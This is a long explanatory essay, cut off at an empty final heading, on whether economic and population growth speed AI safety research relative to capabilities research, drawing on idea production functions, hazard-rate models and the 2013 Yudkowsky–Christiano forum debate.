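# Whether Economic and Population Growth Help or Hurt AI Safety Research Relative to AI Capabilities

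## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Economic growth and population growth both give a society more resources for research. In artificial intelligence (AI), those resources support two kinds of work. Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more. Safety research makes systems of a given capability less likely to cause serious harm. It includes developing methods to train a system toward the goals its developers intend, inspect its internal workings and test it before release. A bigger economy funds more of both kinds of research, so it probably brings very powerful AI sooner and also speeds up the work of making it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in 2013 which effect is larger, and economists have since built models of closely related questions.

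A small example shows why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose a world has 950 AI capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, and powerful AI takes 19,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. Powerful AI then arrives in 20 years, by which time the safety researchers have done 1,000 researcher-years of work. With 10 percent more researchers in each field, the 1,045 capabilities researchers finish in about 18.2 years, and by then the 55 safety researchers have also done 1,000 researcher-years of work. Powerful AI arrives almost two years earlier, with the same amount of safety knowledge.

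In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described the limiting case of this tie: a "universal accelerator", an imaginary intervention that speeds up everything. This would be equivalent to changing the units of time, with the same events in the same order. Broad acceleration, an equal proportional increase in resources for all research, is the closest realistic case, but many processes would keep their old pace. Children would still take two decades to grow up, and elections would still fall on the usual dates. One of the two research fields might also make better use of the extra people. Because the baseline is a tie, even small differences like these determine whether growth helps or hurts safety research relative to capabilities.

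### Three yardsticks

People who argue about whether safety is keeping up often have different quantities in mind. The easiest to count is the safety share, the fraction of AI researchers, money or compute (the chips and data centers that run AI systems) that goes to safety research. In the example above, it is 5 percent of researchers both before and after the increase. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), also uses 5 percent, but of compute, for an AI developer working at full speed. Half of that developer's compute goes to capabilities research and the rest to serving customers. The safety share measures effort but not how much knowledge the effort produces. The share of researchers can also differ from the share of money or compute.

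Another candidate is the difference between the growth rates of safety and capabilities, but this measure is misleading when both speed up. Suppose capabilities, measured on some index, grow at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year and safety knowledge at 20 percent. Capabilities reach ten times their starting level after about 7.7 years, by which time safety knowledge has grown 4.6-fold. Doubling both rates widens the difference from 10 to 20 percentage points, which looks worse for safety, but safety knowledge is still 4.6 times its starting level when capabilities reach the tenfold mark, which now takes half as long.

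That last figure, safety at a given capability level, is how much safety knowledge exists when AI first reaches a stated capability. It is the most useful of these measures because the danger from a system depends on what its developers know when they build and run it. Bostrom reasoned similarly about the "control problem", his name for the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine from acting against human interests. Because nobody can learn from direct experience of such a machine until it is too late, he doubted that the number of years beforehand matters much in itself. He thought the outcome probably depends on how much intellectual progress people have made on the problem by then and how much skill is available to apply it. Gan uses a similar idea in a mathematical model, where safety knowledge is a stock that accumulates and keeps protecting later systems. At a given capability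 and pace of development, each addition of a fixed size to the stock halves the chance of catastrophe.

A serious practical weakness of the yardstick is that it has no unit. As Gan points out, no one has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can count people, dollars and papers, but they then have to infer knowledge from those counts. The yardstick also leaves out skill. Bostrom points out that a developer may have access to a good safety method and apply it badly or not at all.

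### How research effort becomes knowledge

Economists describe the link between effort and knowledge with an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new knowledge from the number of researchers and the knowledge they already hold. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes one version as

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

where A is the stock of existing ideas, the dot marks the rate at which new ones arrive, and R is the number of researchers. In words, the rate of new ideas equals researchers to the power λ times existing ideas to the power φ.

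The exponent λ (lambda) measures parallelizability, the percentage by which research speeds up when the number of people doing it at once rises by 1 percent. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. Values below 1 allow for duplication, as when several teams chase the same result. Gan's numerical scenario uses research compute as the input instead of people, with an exponent of one half, so a developer must quadruple its research compute to double the speed of capabilities research.

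The exponent φ (phi) measures knowledge feedback, which is how existing knowledge affects the pace of new discovery. Suppose the stock of ideas quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. If φ is 0.5, new ideas arrive twice as fast as before, because old discoveries help researchers make new ones. If φ is 0, the pace doesn't change. If φ is −0.5, new ideas arrive half as fast, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

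Even in the helpful case, though, percentage growth slows down. Twice as many new ideas a year, on top of a stock four times as large, is half the growth rate. Only when φ reaches 1 does the flow of new ideas keep up with the stock, so that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. For any φ below 1, growth with a fixed workforce fades toward zero, and the only way to hold it steady is to keep adding researchers. If their number grows at a rate n, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

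$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

If λ and φ are both 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 1 percent a year supports 1 percent annual growth in ideas. If φ is 0 instead, the same workforce growth supports only half a percent.

A society can move a larger fraction of its people into research, but that fraction can't pass 100 percent. It can also educate them better, but Jones argues that schooling makes a researcher more productive by a roughly fixed amount and so can't supply endless growth by itself. Over the very long run, growth therefore depends on an increasing number of people. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the simple model takes as given.

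This theory describes the very long run, so applying its result directly to AI would be a mistake. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more education, better use of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research worldwide. A child born today will not do research for twenty-odd years, so income and research budgets probably matter more than birth rates for AI in the coming decades. National figures are also a poor guide because ideas cross borders. Singapore's growth, for example, does not depend only on its own researchers' discoveries. Machines may also take over part of the research. Jones treats this as one way that growth could speed up without more people. It is central to Gan's scenario, in which the most advanced AI does capabilities research ten times as fast as the first model with the same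 compute.

The returns to research effort equal λ divided by (1 minus φ). This is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1 percent more research input, and it can differ widely between fields. Jones reports, from joint work with Nicholas Bloom and others, that chip density grew steadily by about 35 percent a year for several decades while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, which implies a φ of about 0.8. For the US economy, the data fit a φ of about −2. If λ is 1 in both cases, the returns are 5 for chips and one third for the economy. A permanent 10 percent increase in researchers would then eventually raise chip density by about 60 percent and economy-wide technology by about 3 percent.

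If safety and capabilities research differed by even a fraction of that, they would no longer be tied in the opening example. Theorists have often assumed that there is no difference. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), separate groups of scientists produce consumption technology and safety technology, but both groups have the same λ and φ, so with a fixed split of scientists the two technologies grow at the same long-run rate.

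### Hazard rates and two kinds of risk

Knowledge is only a means here, and several of the growth models leave it out and model the chance of disaster directly. Their basic quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for twelve months adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe during those months is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months no longer applies once a catastrophe has happened.

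How a change of pace affects the total risk depends on where the hazard comes from. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* draws the distinction that nearly everyone uses. State risk builds up with time spent in a certain condition, as when a soldier keeps his head above the parapet. In AI, it comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, since every further month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent over one year at that level and 21 percent over two. Moving to the next level sooner helps if that level is safer.

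Transition risk comes from the step to a new level of technology. (Bostrom called it "step risk"; the philosopher Toby Ord later used "transition risk".) Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. In AI, the step is training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This risk depends mostly on how well people have prepared, so the relevant measure is safety at a given capability level. If most of the danger from AI is transition risk, getting through the period quickly has little value in itself, and safety depends almost entirely on what people know at each step.

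State risk complicates the yardstick in two ways. First, if two worlds reach the same capability with the same safety knowledge, the one that stays at that level longer is in more danger. Second, hazards unrelated to AI continue while the world waits for it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs a constant background rate of death from disease, aging and other ordinary causes against a one-off risk at the launch of superintelligent AI. In this model, delay gives safety work time to reduce the launch risk, but people die in the meantime. A world could therefore reach powerful AI with less safety knowledge and still, on some assumptions, face less risk overall.

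### How broad growth could break the tie

The two kinds of research may respond differently to extra effort. If crowding is worse in safety, with a λ of 0.5 against 1 for capabilities, then 10 percent more researchers in the opening example would mean roughly 5 percent less safety knowledge when powerful AI arrives. If the exponents were swapped, there would be about 5 percent more. (Both figures ignore φ.) There are arguments for each case. In 2014 Bostrom expected experiments to matter much less for the control problem than for building AI, and thought that progress on it would depend especially on extreme intellectual ability. If so, adding ordinary researchers might do little for safety. But safety work has become more experimental than he expected. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that safety work is much more productive now that researchers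 can use current models. If Amodei is right, some safety work can't get far until capabilities have advanced, and extra years before that point are worth less than they seem.

Wealth may also change the safety share. Economists expect richer people to give up a larger share of their consumption for protection, because they gain less from another dollar of spending and have more to lose. This is called the wealth effect on safety. If growth raised the safety share from the 5 percent in the opening example to 6 percent, safety knowledge on arrival would rise by about a fifth, a far larger change than the crowding effect just described. A similar decline in the share would reduce safety knowledge by a similar amount, and the idea production function does not rule out such a decline.

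Finally, some processes proceed at the same pace however fast the economy grows. Bostrom lists slow trends that might make it safer for powerful AI to arrive later, among them less violence, better international coordination and more practice in thinking about global risks. He notes that growth speeds up some of these trends by improving nutrition and schooling. To the extent that the trends don't speed up with growth, faster growth across the economy means that powerful AI arrives when the world is less prepared.

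Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's later paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), mostly favors acceleration but gives an extreme example of this. In the example, the hazard rate at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², and research cannot make that factor shrink faster. Technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all future time is 2, which gives a survival probability of about 14 percent. If faster growth raises k to 1.5, the hazard rate falls too slowly for the total to stay finite, and the probability of long-run survival is zero.

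## The informal debate since 2013

The question in its present form goes back to a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), and the argument in its comments. Yudkowsky had always thought growth was good for people, and still thought so for any future of steady technological progress, but he doubted that the future would be like that. He expected it to depend on a race between "Friendly AI" (FAI), a powerful system whose goals stay compatible with human welfare, and "unFriendly AI", a powerful system without such goals. If so, the value of growth depended on which side it helped more.

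### Why a slower economy might help

Yudkowsky thought the most likely reason for failure was a lack of time to build a theory of stable self-improvement, an account of how an AI system could rewrite itself repeatedly and keep its original goals. (Giving the system the right goals in the first place worried him somewhat less.) Work of this sort is serial. Each insight depends on earlier ones, so additional mathematicians can't start on later steps until the earlier ones are finished. He thought capabilities research was easier to divide, because a team can build a working system from pieces that different people make at the same time. He also thought it gained more from computing power. A richer economy supplies more people and more computers, and on this view both help capabilities more than safety.

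An extreme case shows how large the effect could be. In the opening example, having 10 percent more researchers shortened the time to powerful AI from 20 years to about 18.2. Suppose safety research consists of a chain of results that each take one year, however many people work on them. Researchers would complete 20 of these results before powerful AI arrives in the original world, but only 18 in the world with more researchers.

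Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world where the deadline fell in 2055 to one where it fell in 2035. Counting from 2013, the later deadline allows 42 steps of such a chain instead of 22. If only a complete theory is useful, the extra two decades matter only if the chain has between 23 and 42 steps, because a shorter chain would be finished in time in both worlds and a longer one in neither.

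He anticipated the reply that growth also funds safety work. He agreed that it does, but said it also funds the rest of the AI field, most of which works on capabilities. A richer world might also produce more geniuses, or find a way to raise human intelligence sooner. He replied that some of the geniuses would work on capabilities, and that there might be less time to use the higher intelligence before powerful AI arrived. He was right that anyone who counts a benefit of growth must also count the earlier arrival of AI, but this doesn't establish his conclusion. If growth raises both research budgets in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, and his conclusion depends on the claim that capabilities research makes better use of the extra people and computers.

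Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should seize chances to help growth along or avoid them. He faced this choice himself, as he had some ideas for raising a country's growth rate, including a network of self-driving electric cars, and felt reluctant to publish them. He did not propose slowing the economy down. He expected any such attempt to have a very small effect, and he thought many of them would be risky.

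### What keeps its old pace

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments below the post. He also started from the premise that speeding up everything is neutral, so he argued that the effect of growth depends on what it accelerates and what it doesn't. In his view, economic activity accelerates nearly everything people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, but not aging, disease or natural disasters. Wars, accidents and resource depletion fall somewhere in between, because growth speeds up only some of their causes. Most of the things that lag behind are bad, so a faster-growing world goes through fewer of them before it reaches any given technology. People also get more done in a lifetime. If everything becomes 1 percent more efficient and people age at the same rate, each person gets 1 percent more education.

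In *The value of prosperity*, Christiano (2013) applied this reasoning to a 1 percent rise in everyone's real income. He conceded that some harms are byproducts of productive activity and that private interests can differ from society's. This is a large concession for AI, because a company that builds a more capable system collects the profit but bears only part of the danger. The assumption that people are mostly trying to do good things is therefore weakest in the AI industry.

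Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky's argument required too many things to be true at once. He listed five premises and saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of them. Yudkowsky replied by giving his own odds.

| Premise | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Future welfare depends mostly on whether powerful AI is friendly | at most 1 in 2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favor |
| Powerful AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | at most 1 in 2 | not needed |
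| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | at most 1 in 2 | 2:1 to 4:1 in favor, combined with the next premise |
| Serial depth is the main extra difficulty of that theory | at most 1 in 2 | combined with the premise above |
| A 1 percent boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | at most 1 in 2 | 10:1 or better |

Christiano put the chance that all five premises were true at less than 1 percent. (Five independent premises at 50 percent each would give about 3 percent, so he must have put some of them lower.) He guessed that even if the story were true, one year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future only 0.002 percent worse, for an expected loss of about 0.00002 percent. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was probably several orders of magnitude larger. Yudkowsky's odds, multiplied together, give a probability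 between 50 and 66 percent.

Yudkowsky objected that anyone can make an event, even the moon landing, look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and leaving out the alternative routes. He had a point about the third and fourth premises, which overlap heavily. He also said the effect's size didn't matter because he was estimating only its sign. That seems wrong as a defense of the overall conclusion, because growth has other effects that push the other way, and nobody can work out the net effect without knowing their sizes. Yudkowsky allowed that these other effects might conceivably reverse the sign, though he had not yet seen a convincing one.

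Christiano also objected to the inference that more workers would make research more parallel. If a million knowledge workers appeared this year and left next year, he wrote, output would rise for a year, but AI research would not obviously become more parallel unless a big part of the relevant work was happening that year. He also saw no reason why adding people to a field should reduce understanding. People don't expect extra engineers to leave a dam less well understood because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. Large neural networks are a partial counterexample. Their developers learned how to build them long before anyone could explain in much detail how they work inside, and extra people and computers helped more with building them than with explaining them.

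### The same development, ten years earlier

Yudkowsky made the exchange clearer by restating the question. He asked whether humanity would be in a better or worse position on AI safety if the century from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. People who ask whether growth is good for AI safety tend instead to compare a rich world with a poor one, and the rich one looks wiser and better governed.

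Both worlds in this comparison have the same technology and wealth, so any benefit that comes only from being richer is the same in both. They differ only in what depends on the number of years: time for ideas to build on one another, generational change, and the spread of social movements, as well as wars and epidemics. This comparison is close to asking about safety at a given capability level.

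Some of Christiano's examples are weaker under this framing. He had suggested that better education and public discussion might lead someone to delay running a dangerous system, or help researchers recognize that one approach was safer than another. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would do this, since the decision would come at the same stage of scientific development but after fewer years of thought. Christiano replied by pointing to the slow processes, arguing that faster growth would mean fewer wars before each technological milestone and more learning in each lifetime. That argument still holds under this framing, but some processes that depend on calendar time are helpful and others are harmful, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had measurements to show which set was larger.

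Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, framed the same question in terms of how much wisdom a society has per unit of GDP. He argued that if people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of building AI, their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but by less than they did over the centuries that followed. But the answer depends on what brings AI about. If AI arrives when the economy reaches a certain size, slower growth gives people longer to adapt. If it arrives after a certain total of accumulated output, a stagnant world will also reach AI, but may have learned little by then.

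Christiano was much less enthusiastic about progress in a later essay, *On progress and prosperity* (2014), than his comments might suggest. He granted that economic and technological progress does enormous good for people alive now and for the next few generations, but he doubted its value in the very long run. Because growth has physical limits, he argued, progress will have almost run its course by the time our distant descendants are alive, however quickly people get there. A permanent disaster could still change their lives, and he thought that nearly all the risk of one comes from human activity. (In the discussion below the essay, he put the yearly chance of a decisive natural disaster or contact with aliens at under 0.01 percent.) Faster progress gives people better means of coping with dangers of their own making, but it brings those dangers closer at almost the same rate. Replacing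 the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, for example, would have made the nineteenth century far more pleasant, but the same events would then have followed a hundred years early.

Christiano concluded that the relative pace of different kinds of knowledge matters about ten times as much as the overall pace. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2013, since in both years he treated uniform acceleration as roughly neutral for the long run, with a modest benefit. By 2014 he also described one possible source of that benefit as speculative, namely that faster progress makes a society work better. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore narrower than the tone of the thread suggests. Neither thought that growth had much effect on the long-term outcome, and they disagreed about whether that small effect was good or bad.

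### More people or more productive people

In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace (2013), who writes about the future of AI, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but reached the opposite conclusion. She pointed out that when the economy grows without much population growth, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, and fewer projects pass to newcomers who have to learn everything from the beginning. This kind of growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because everyone can do more before a given date.

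Her point changes the result of the serial example. If the 10 percent increase comes from more productive researchers instead of more researchers, powerful AI still arrives after 18.2 years, but each step of the safety chain now takes about 11 months. The safety researchers therefore complete all 20 steps in time, and the result is again a tie. Fewer handovers between researchers might even put safety slightly ahead. The serial argument therefore applies mostly to growth in the number of researchers, whether from population growth or bigger research budgets, and much less to growth in output per person.

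This reply has two weak points. First, Grace's examples, self-driving cars and better coffee lids, save time for other things. A researcher who no longer has to drive has more hours to think, but the hours in a day are limited, and thinking itself may not get faster. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up some activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find this obvious. Second, she assumed that the number of AI researchers would stay about the same in a more productive economy. The field has since grown much faster than the population, although general economic growth is probably not the main reason.

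### Time for something to change

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the forum, offered an argument in the same discussion that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into dangerous AI and 1 into safe AI. With no economic growth, dangerous AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work are done by then, so the world fails unless something changes. Without growth, there are about 65 more years in which that change could happen.

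The argument therefore depends on where the change would come from. Yudkowsky suggested the community around LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, which he said was growing faster than the economy. Such a movement can have a large effect. Suppose that in Dai's example safety effort grows by 10 percent a year whatever the economy does. Safety researchers then complete their 2,000 units after about 56 years. In the stagnant world, this is more than 40 years before dangerous AI arrives, but in the world with 5 percent growth, they have completed only about 300 units by the time it arrives.

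The commenter owencb thought this was perhaps the strongest reason to worry about growth. He added that the movement's growth probably responds to the economy. If 1 percent faster economic growth made the movement grow 1 percent faster, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear. He guessed that the true response was between zero and 1 percent, and was more confident of the lower limit. He also suggested that richer societies have a larger fraction of people doing work with no short-term benefit, such as AI safety, which would raise the safety share.

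Tomasik reports two reasons that Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and global risks, gave on Facebook for thinking that a slow-growth world would be a worse place to wait in. One is that high and rising incomes per person tend to go together with liberal values, stable democracy and peace. The other is that progress in AI may be only loosely connected with growth in the economy as a whole. Tomasik adds that if stagnation causes wars, the wars could set off an AI arms race, and slower growth would then bring powerful AI sooner. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point, using the example that a cold war between the United States and China would slow both economies and speed up military research. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other effect can dominate it.

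Tomasik noticed a gap in Shulman's first point. A rich country may be peaceful because of its level of income, in which case a slower-growing world would be just as peaceful once it reached the same level. Only a benefit from growth itself counts here. There may be one, since people in a growing economy can all gain at once while people in a stagnant one mostly gain at each other's expense, but the association between income and peace doesn't establish it. Shulman's second point is harder to answer. It implies that growth has only a weak influence on AI in either direction, which is a reason to care less about the dispute.

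Dai had assumed before the debate that slower growth was better, and he wrote afterward that he should perhaps be less certain. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question the same conclusion but not reject it.

### How the premises have held up

The claim that safety research is serial depends most on how people pictured that research in 2013. If the work is to build a mathematical theory of self-improving systems, it is reasonable to expect long chains of insight. Even then, owencb doubted that safety research was much more serial than capabilities research, because practices such as peer review already let mathematicians divide up work that looks naturally serial. Another commenter, Vaniver, suspected that people are biased towards seeing their own work as a chain of insights and other people's as separable tasks. To test for this, he suggested asking whether you would rather have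 two copies of yourself for six months or one for a year, and then asking the same about someone in another field. A strong preference for the single year only in your own case would suggest the bias.

Little evidence had appeared by May 2020, when a LessWrong user posted the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* The user found the claim intuitive but could not find an article on it, and asked for a source. One answer cited Yudkowsky's post, and another cited a podcast interview in which Christiano appeared to reject the claim.

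Much safety work is now experimental. For example, researchers train a model to misbehave and then try to correct it. Many teams can do this at once on different models and failures, so the work is easier to divide than the theoretical work Yudkowsky had in mind. Some experiments still have to wait for more capable models, but they can begin sooner if capabilities advance faster.

The time between new models also limits how much safety research can be done on each one. Suppose developers produce a stronger model every 12 months, and one round of safety experiments takes four months, including the time to understand the results and plan the next round. Researchers can then complete three rounds on each model. If the interval falls to eight months and a round still takes four, they can complete only two. Broad acceleration could also shorten each round by making more computing power or better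 tools available, but the time people need to think about results may not shrink much.

Yudkowsky's claim about computing power also needs revising. Theoretical safety research needs little computing power, but experiments on large models need a lot, so cheaper computing now helps both safety and capabilities research. Capabilities research probably still gains more, because developers can use extra computing directly to train larger models or train them for longer. There is less reason to think that economic growth makes chips improve faster. The commenter jimrandomh argued that chip development was more clearly serial than safety research, because it already had all the money it could use and safety research did not. If he was right, economic growth produces more chips but not much better ones, and extra money might help safety research more than chip development. Yudkowsky replied that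 more people could still speed up dangerous AI even if chips improved at the same rate.

Christiano's objections also apply less well today. In 2013 he could reasonably doubt that much of the relevant AI work was already under way. In the same exchange, he said that economic progress has a more direct effect on AI when the two are close in time, and that indirect effects dominate when they are further apart. Powerful AI is now much closer, so a million extra knowledge workers this year would include people who worked on the systems in question. The indirect benefits he listed have less time to take effect. Better schooling for today's children, for instance, will do little to improve the decisions developers make in the next five years.

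The other change is that AI systems have begun to do research themselves. A system that reasons ten times as fast as people would need one year for a chain of insights that takes them ten, so a later deadline is worth less once such systems exist. Extra computing power can run more copies of a system, which adds parallel work, or larger models. In a discussion of the economics of AI published by the research group Epoch AI, one speaker argued that a single integrated mind several times larger may avoid much of the loss from dividing work among separate people. Assuming a fixed penalty for parallel research would then be too pessimistic. If this also holds for safety research, computing power could do some of the work for which Yudkowsky wanted the extra twenty years, provided developers use it for safety.

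## Growth models in which the safety share is fixed

Much of the informal debate came down to whether capabilities research makes better use of extra people than safety research does. Growth theory can show what would follow if it does, and how large the effect would be. The simplest models hold the safety share fixed, so a larger population puts proportionally more people into both kinds of research. Real societies probably don't behave this way, since richer people tend to buy more protection, but the assumption separates the effect of speeding up both kinds of research from the effect of changing the balance between them.

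### Two stocks of ideas

Population matters in growth theory because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A company that opens a second chip factory needs more machines and workers, but it can reuse the chip design. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) traces the argument back to 1682, when William Petty, an early writer on taxation, observed that an ingenious person is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. In the 1960s, the economists Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus each derived a stronger result, that population growth drives long-run growth in income per person. Nordhaus called this "peculiar", but Phelps soon came to believe it and wrote that he would not rerun history with smaller populations because Mozart might never have been born.

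Several well-known models from around 1990 implied that the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this, and proposed an early version of semi-endogenous growth theory instead.

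In his 2019 paper, Aschenbrenner took Jones's version and divided the economy into two sectors. One makes consumption goods. The other makes safety goods, a broad category that includes pollution control, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and protective measures in laboratories. Each sector has workers, who produce the goods, and scientists, who find better ways to produce them. If A is the stock of consumption ideas, B the stock of safety ideas, and R the number of scientists in each sector, then

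$$\dot{A} = R_A^{\lambda} A^{\phi} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot{B} = R_B^{\lambda} B^{\phi}$$

with the same λ and φ in both equations and φ below 1. The population grows at rate n. Fixed fractions of it go into each of the four jobs, so both groups of scientists also grow at rate n.

The long-run growth rate is the λn/(1 − φ) of the one-sector model, and it takes two steps to derive. Dividing the equation for consumption ideas by A gives a growth rate of

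$$g_A = \frac{R_A^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

The growth rate of A, g_A, can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow at the same rate. The numerator grows at λn and the denominator at (1 − φ)g_A, so g_A must equal λn/(1 − φ). The same derivation gives the same growth rate for safety ideas.

The safety share does not appear in this result. It affects the eventual size of the stock of safety ideas, but not its long-run growth rate. If the returns to research effort are 2, raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all scientists would eventually quadruple the stock compared with its old path. After a long transition, the stock would again grow at the old rate.

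Both stocks grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. Faster population growth makes both stocks grow faster, but the world still has the same level of safety technology when consumption technology reaches any given level. As in the opening example, faster growth favors neither sector, but only because the model gives both the same λ and φ. Aschenbrenner made this assumption because he saw no reason to think research works differently in the two sectors, and he had no separate data for safety.

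### From ideas to hazard

Aschenbrenner connects the two sectors to danger through the hazard rate:

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\, C^{\epsilon} H^{-\beta}$$

Here C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. One percent more consumption raises the hazard rate by ε percent, and one percent more safety goods lowers it by β percent. He uses totals rather than per-person amounts because, for instance, the climate responds to total emissions.

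Proposition 1 in his paper gives the consequence of fixed shares. Let α be the percentage by which a worker's output rises with 1 percent more ideas. Consumption per person then grows at g = αλn/(1 − φ). Total consumption grows at g + n, because there are also more people, and so does the output of safety goods. The hazard rate therefore grows at

$$(\epsilon - \beta)(g + n)$$

If α = 1, λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and ε − β = 0.1, population growth of 1 percent a year makes consumption per person grow by 2 percent and total consumption by 3 percent, so the hazard rate grows by 0.3 percent a year. With population growth of 2 percent, total consumption grows by 6 percent and the hazard rate by 0.6 percent.

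Faster population growth here raises the risk of catastrophe over a fixed number of years but lowers the risk incurred before total consumption reaches a given level. Suppose both worlds have settled into steady growth and start with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a common benchmark that Aschenbrenner also uses. Over the next 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 11.0 percent in the slower world and 12.8 percent in the faster one. By the time total consumption has grown tenfold, the cumulative risk is about 8.3 percent in the slower world and only 4.2 percent in the faster one, because the two worlds have the same hazard rate at each level of consumption and the faster world spends half as long there.

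That advantage exists because all the risk in this model is state risk. If it were all transition risk, both worlds would face the same risk in reaching tenfold consumption.

Over the very long run, the sign of ε − β matters more than the pace of growth. If ε is smaller than β, the hazard rate shrinks exponentially and its total over all future time is finite, so civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth raises that chance. With ε − β = −0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, it is about 72 percent with 1 percent population growth and 85 percent with 2 percent. If ε equals or exceeds β, the hazard rate never falls, and with fixed shares a catastrophe eventually happens at any pace of growth.

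Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. Technological risk seems to have risen over the past century, while the fraction of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. In his formula, both can be true only if ε exceeds β. The evidence is weak because he had no good data on either trend. Much of the rise in risk also came with nuclear weapons, and the effect of one discovery is weak evidence of how the hazard rate responds to a gradual increase in consumption.

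The formula also fits AI only loosely. It treats a dollar spent on haircuts as being as dangerous as a dollar spent on AI systems. It does capture that a design hurts nobody until someone builds and uses it. But one sufficiently powerful system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case the level of technology would matter more than the quantity of goods.

### When the two fields differ

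Aschenbrenner's shared λ and φ rule out any difference in how the two kinds of research respond to extra people. The calculations from here on are worked out from the standard idea production function, with separate values for each field, and do not come from his paper. Let K be capabilities knowledge, S safety knowledge and L the total number of AI researchers, with fixed fractions k and s of them in the two fields:

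$$\dot{K} = (kL)^{\lambda_K} K^{\phi_K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot{S} = (sL)^{\lambda_S} S^{\phi_S}$$

In the long run, each stock's growth rate equals its returns to research effort times the growth rate of L. If the returns are 1.5 for capabilities and 0.5 for safety, and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, capabilities grow by 6 percent a year and safety by 2 percent. If the number of researchers grows by 5 percent, the rates are 7.5 and 2.5 percent. The difference widens from 4 to 5 percentage points, but the ratio is still 3 to 1, so in both cases safety knowledge grows about 2.2-fold in the time it takes capabilities to grow tenfold.

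Low returns to safety research are therefore bad whether growth is fast or slow. Believing that safety research has lower returns than capabilities research is not, by itself, a reason to prefer slower growth.

These growth rates leave out one thing, which is how much safety knowledge each world has to begin with on its long-run path. Dividing one production function by the other brings it in, because it gives the safety knowledge that people gain for each unit of capability:

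$$\frac{dS}{dK} = \frac{s^{\lambda_S}}{k^{\lambda_K}} \; L^{\lambda_S-\lambda_K} \; \frac{S^{\phi_S}}{K^{\phi_K}}$$

The number of researchers appears only in the middle term. If λ_S is smaller than λ_K, the exponent is negative, and a larger workforce gains less safety knowledge per unit of capability. If λ_S is larger, a larger workforce gains more. If the two are equal, the size of the workforce makes no difference.

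Knowledge feedback, φ, does not influence the direction of the effect. Two worlds with the same K and S get the same help or hindrance from it whatever the size of their workforces, so only crowding distinguishes them.

Spillovers between the fields don't reverse the direction either, as long as they depend on what people know and not on how many people there are. Better AI models give safety researchers better things to study, and some safety research produces training methods that make systems more useful. To allow for this, we can let the pace of each field depend on both K and S in any way. Suppose λ_S is below λ_K, and two worlds start with the same knowledge and have constant workforces, one 10 percent larger than the other. Whenever both worlds have the same K and S, the larger one gains less safety knowledge with the next unit of capability. If its safety knowledge ever caught up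 at the same level of capability, it would immediately fall behind again. Spillovers can still make the gap much larger or smaller.

### How large the effect is

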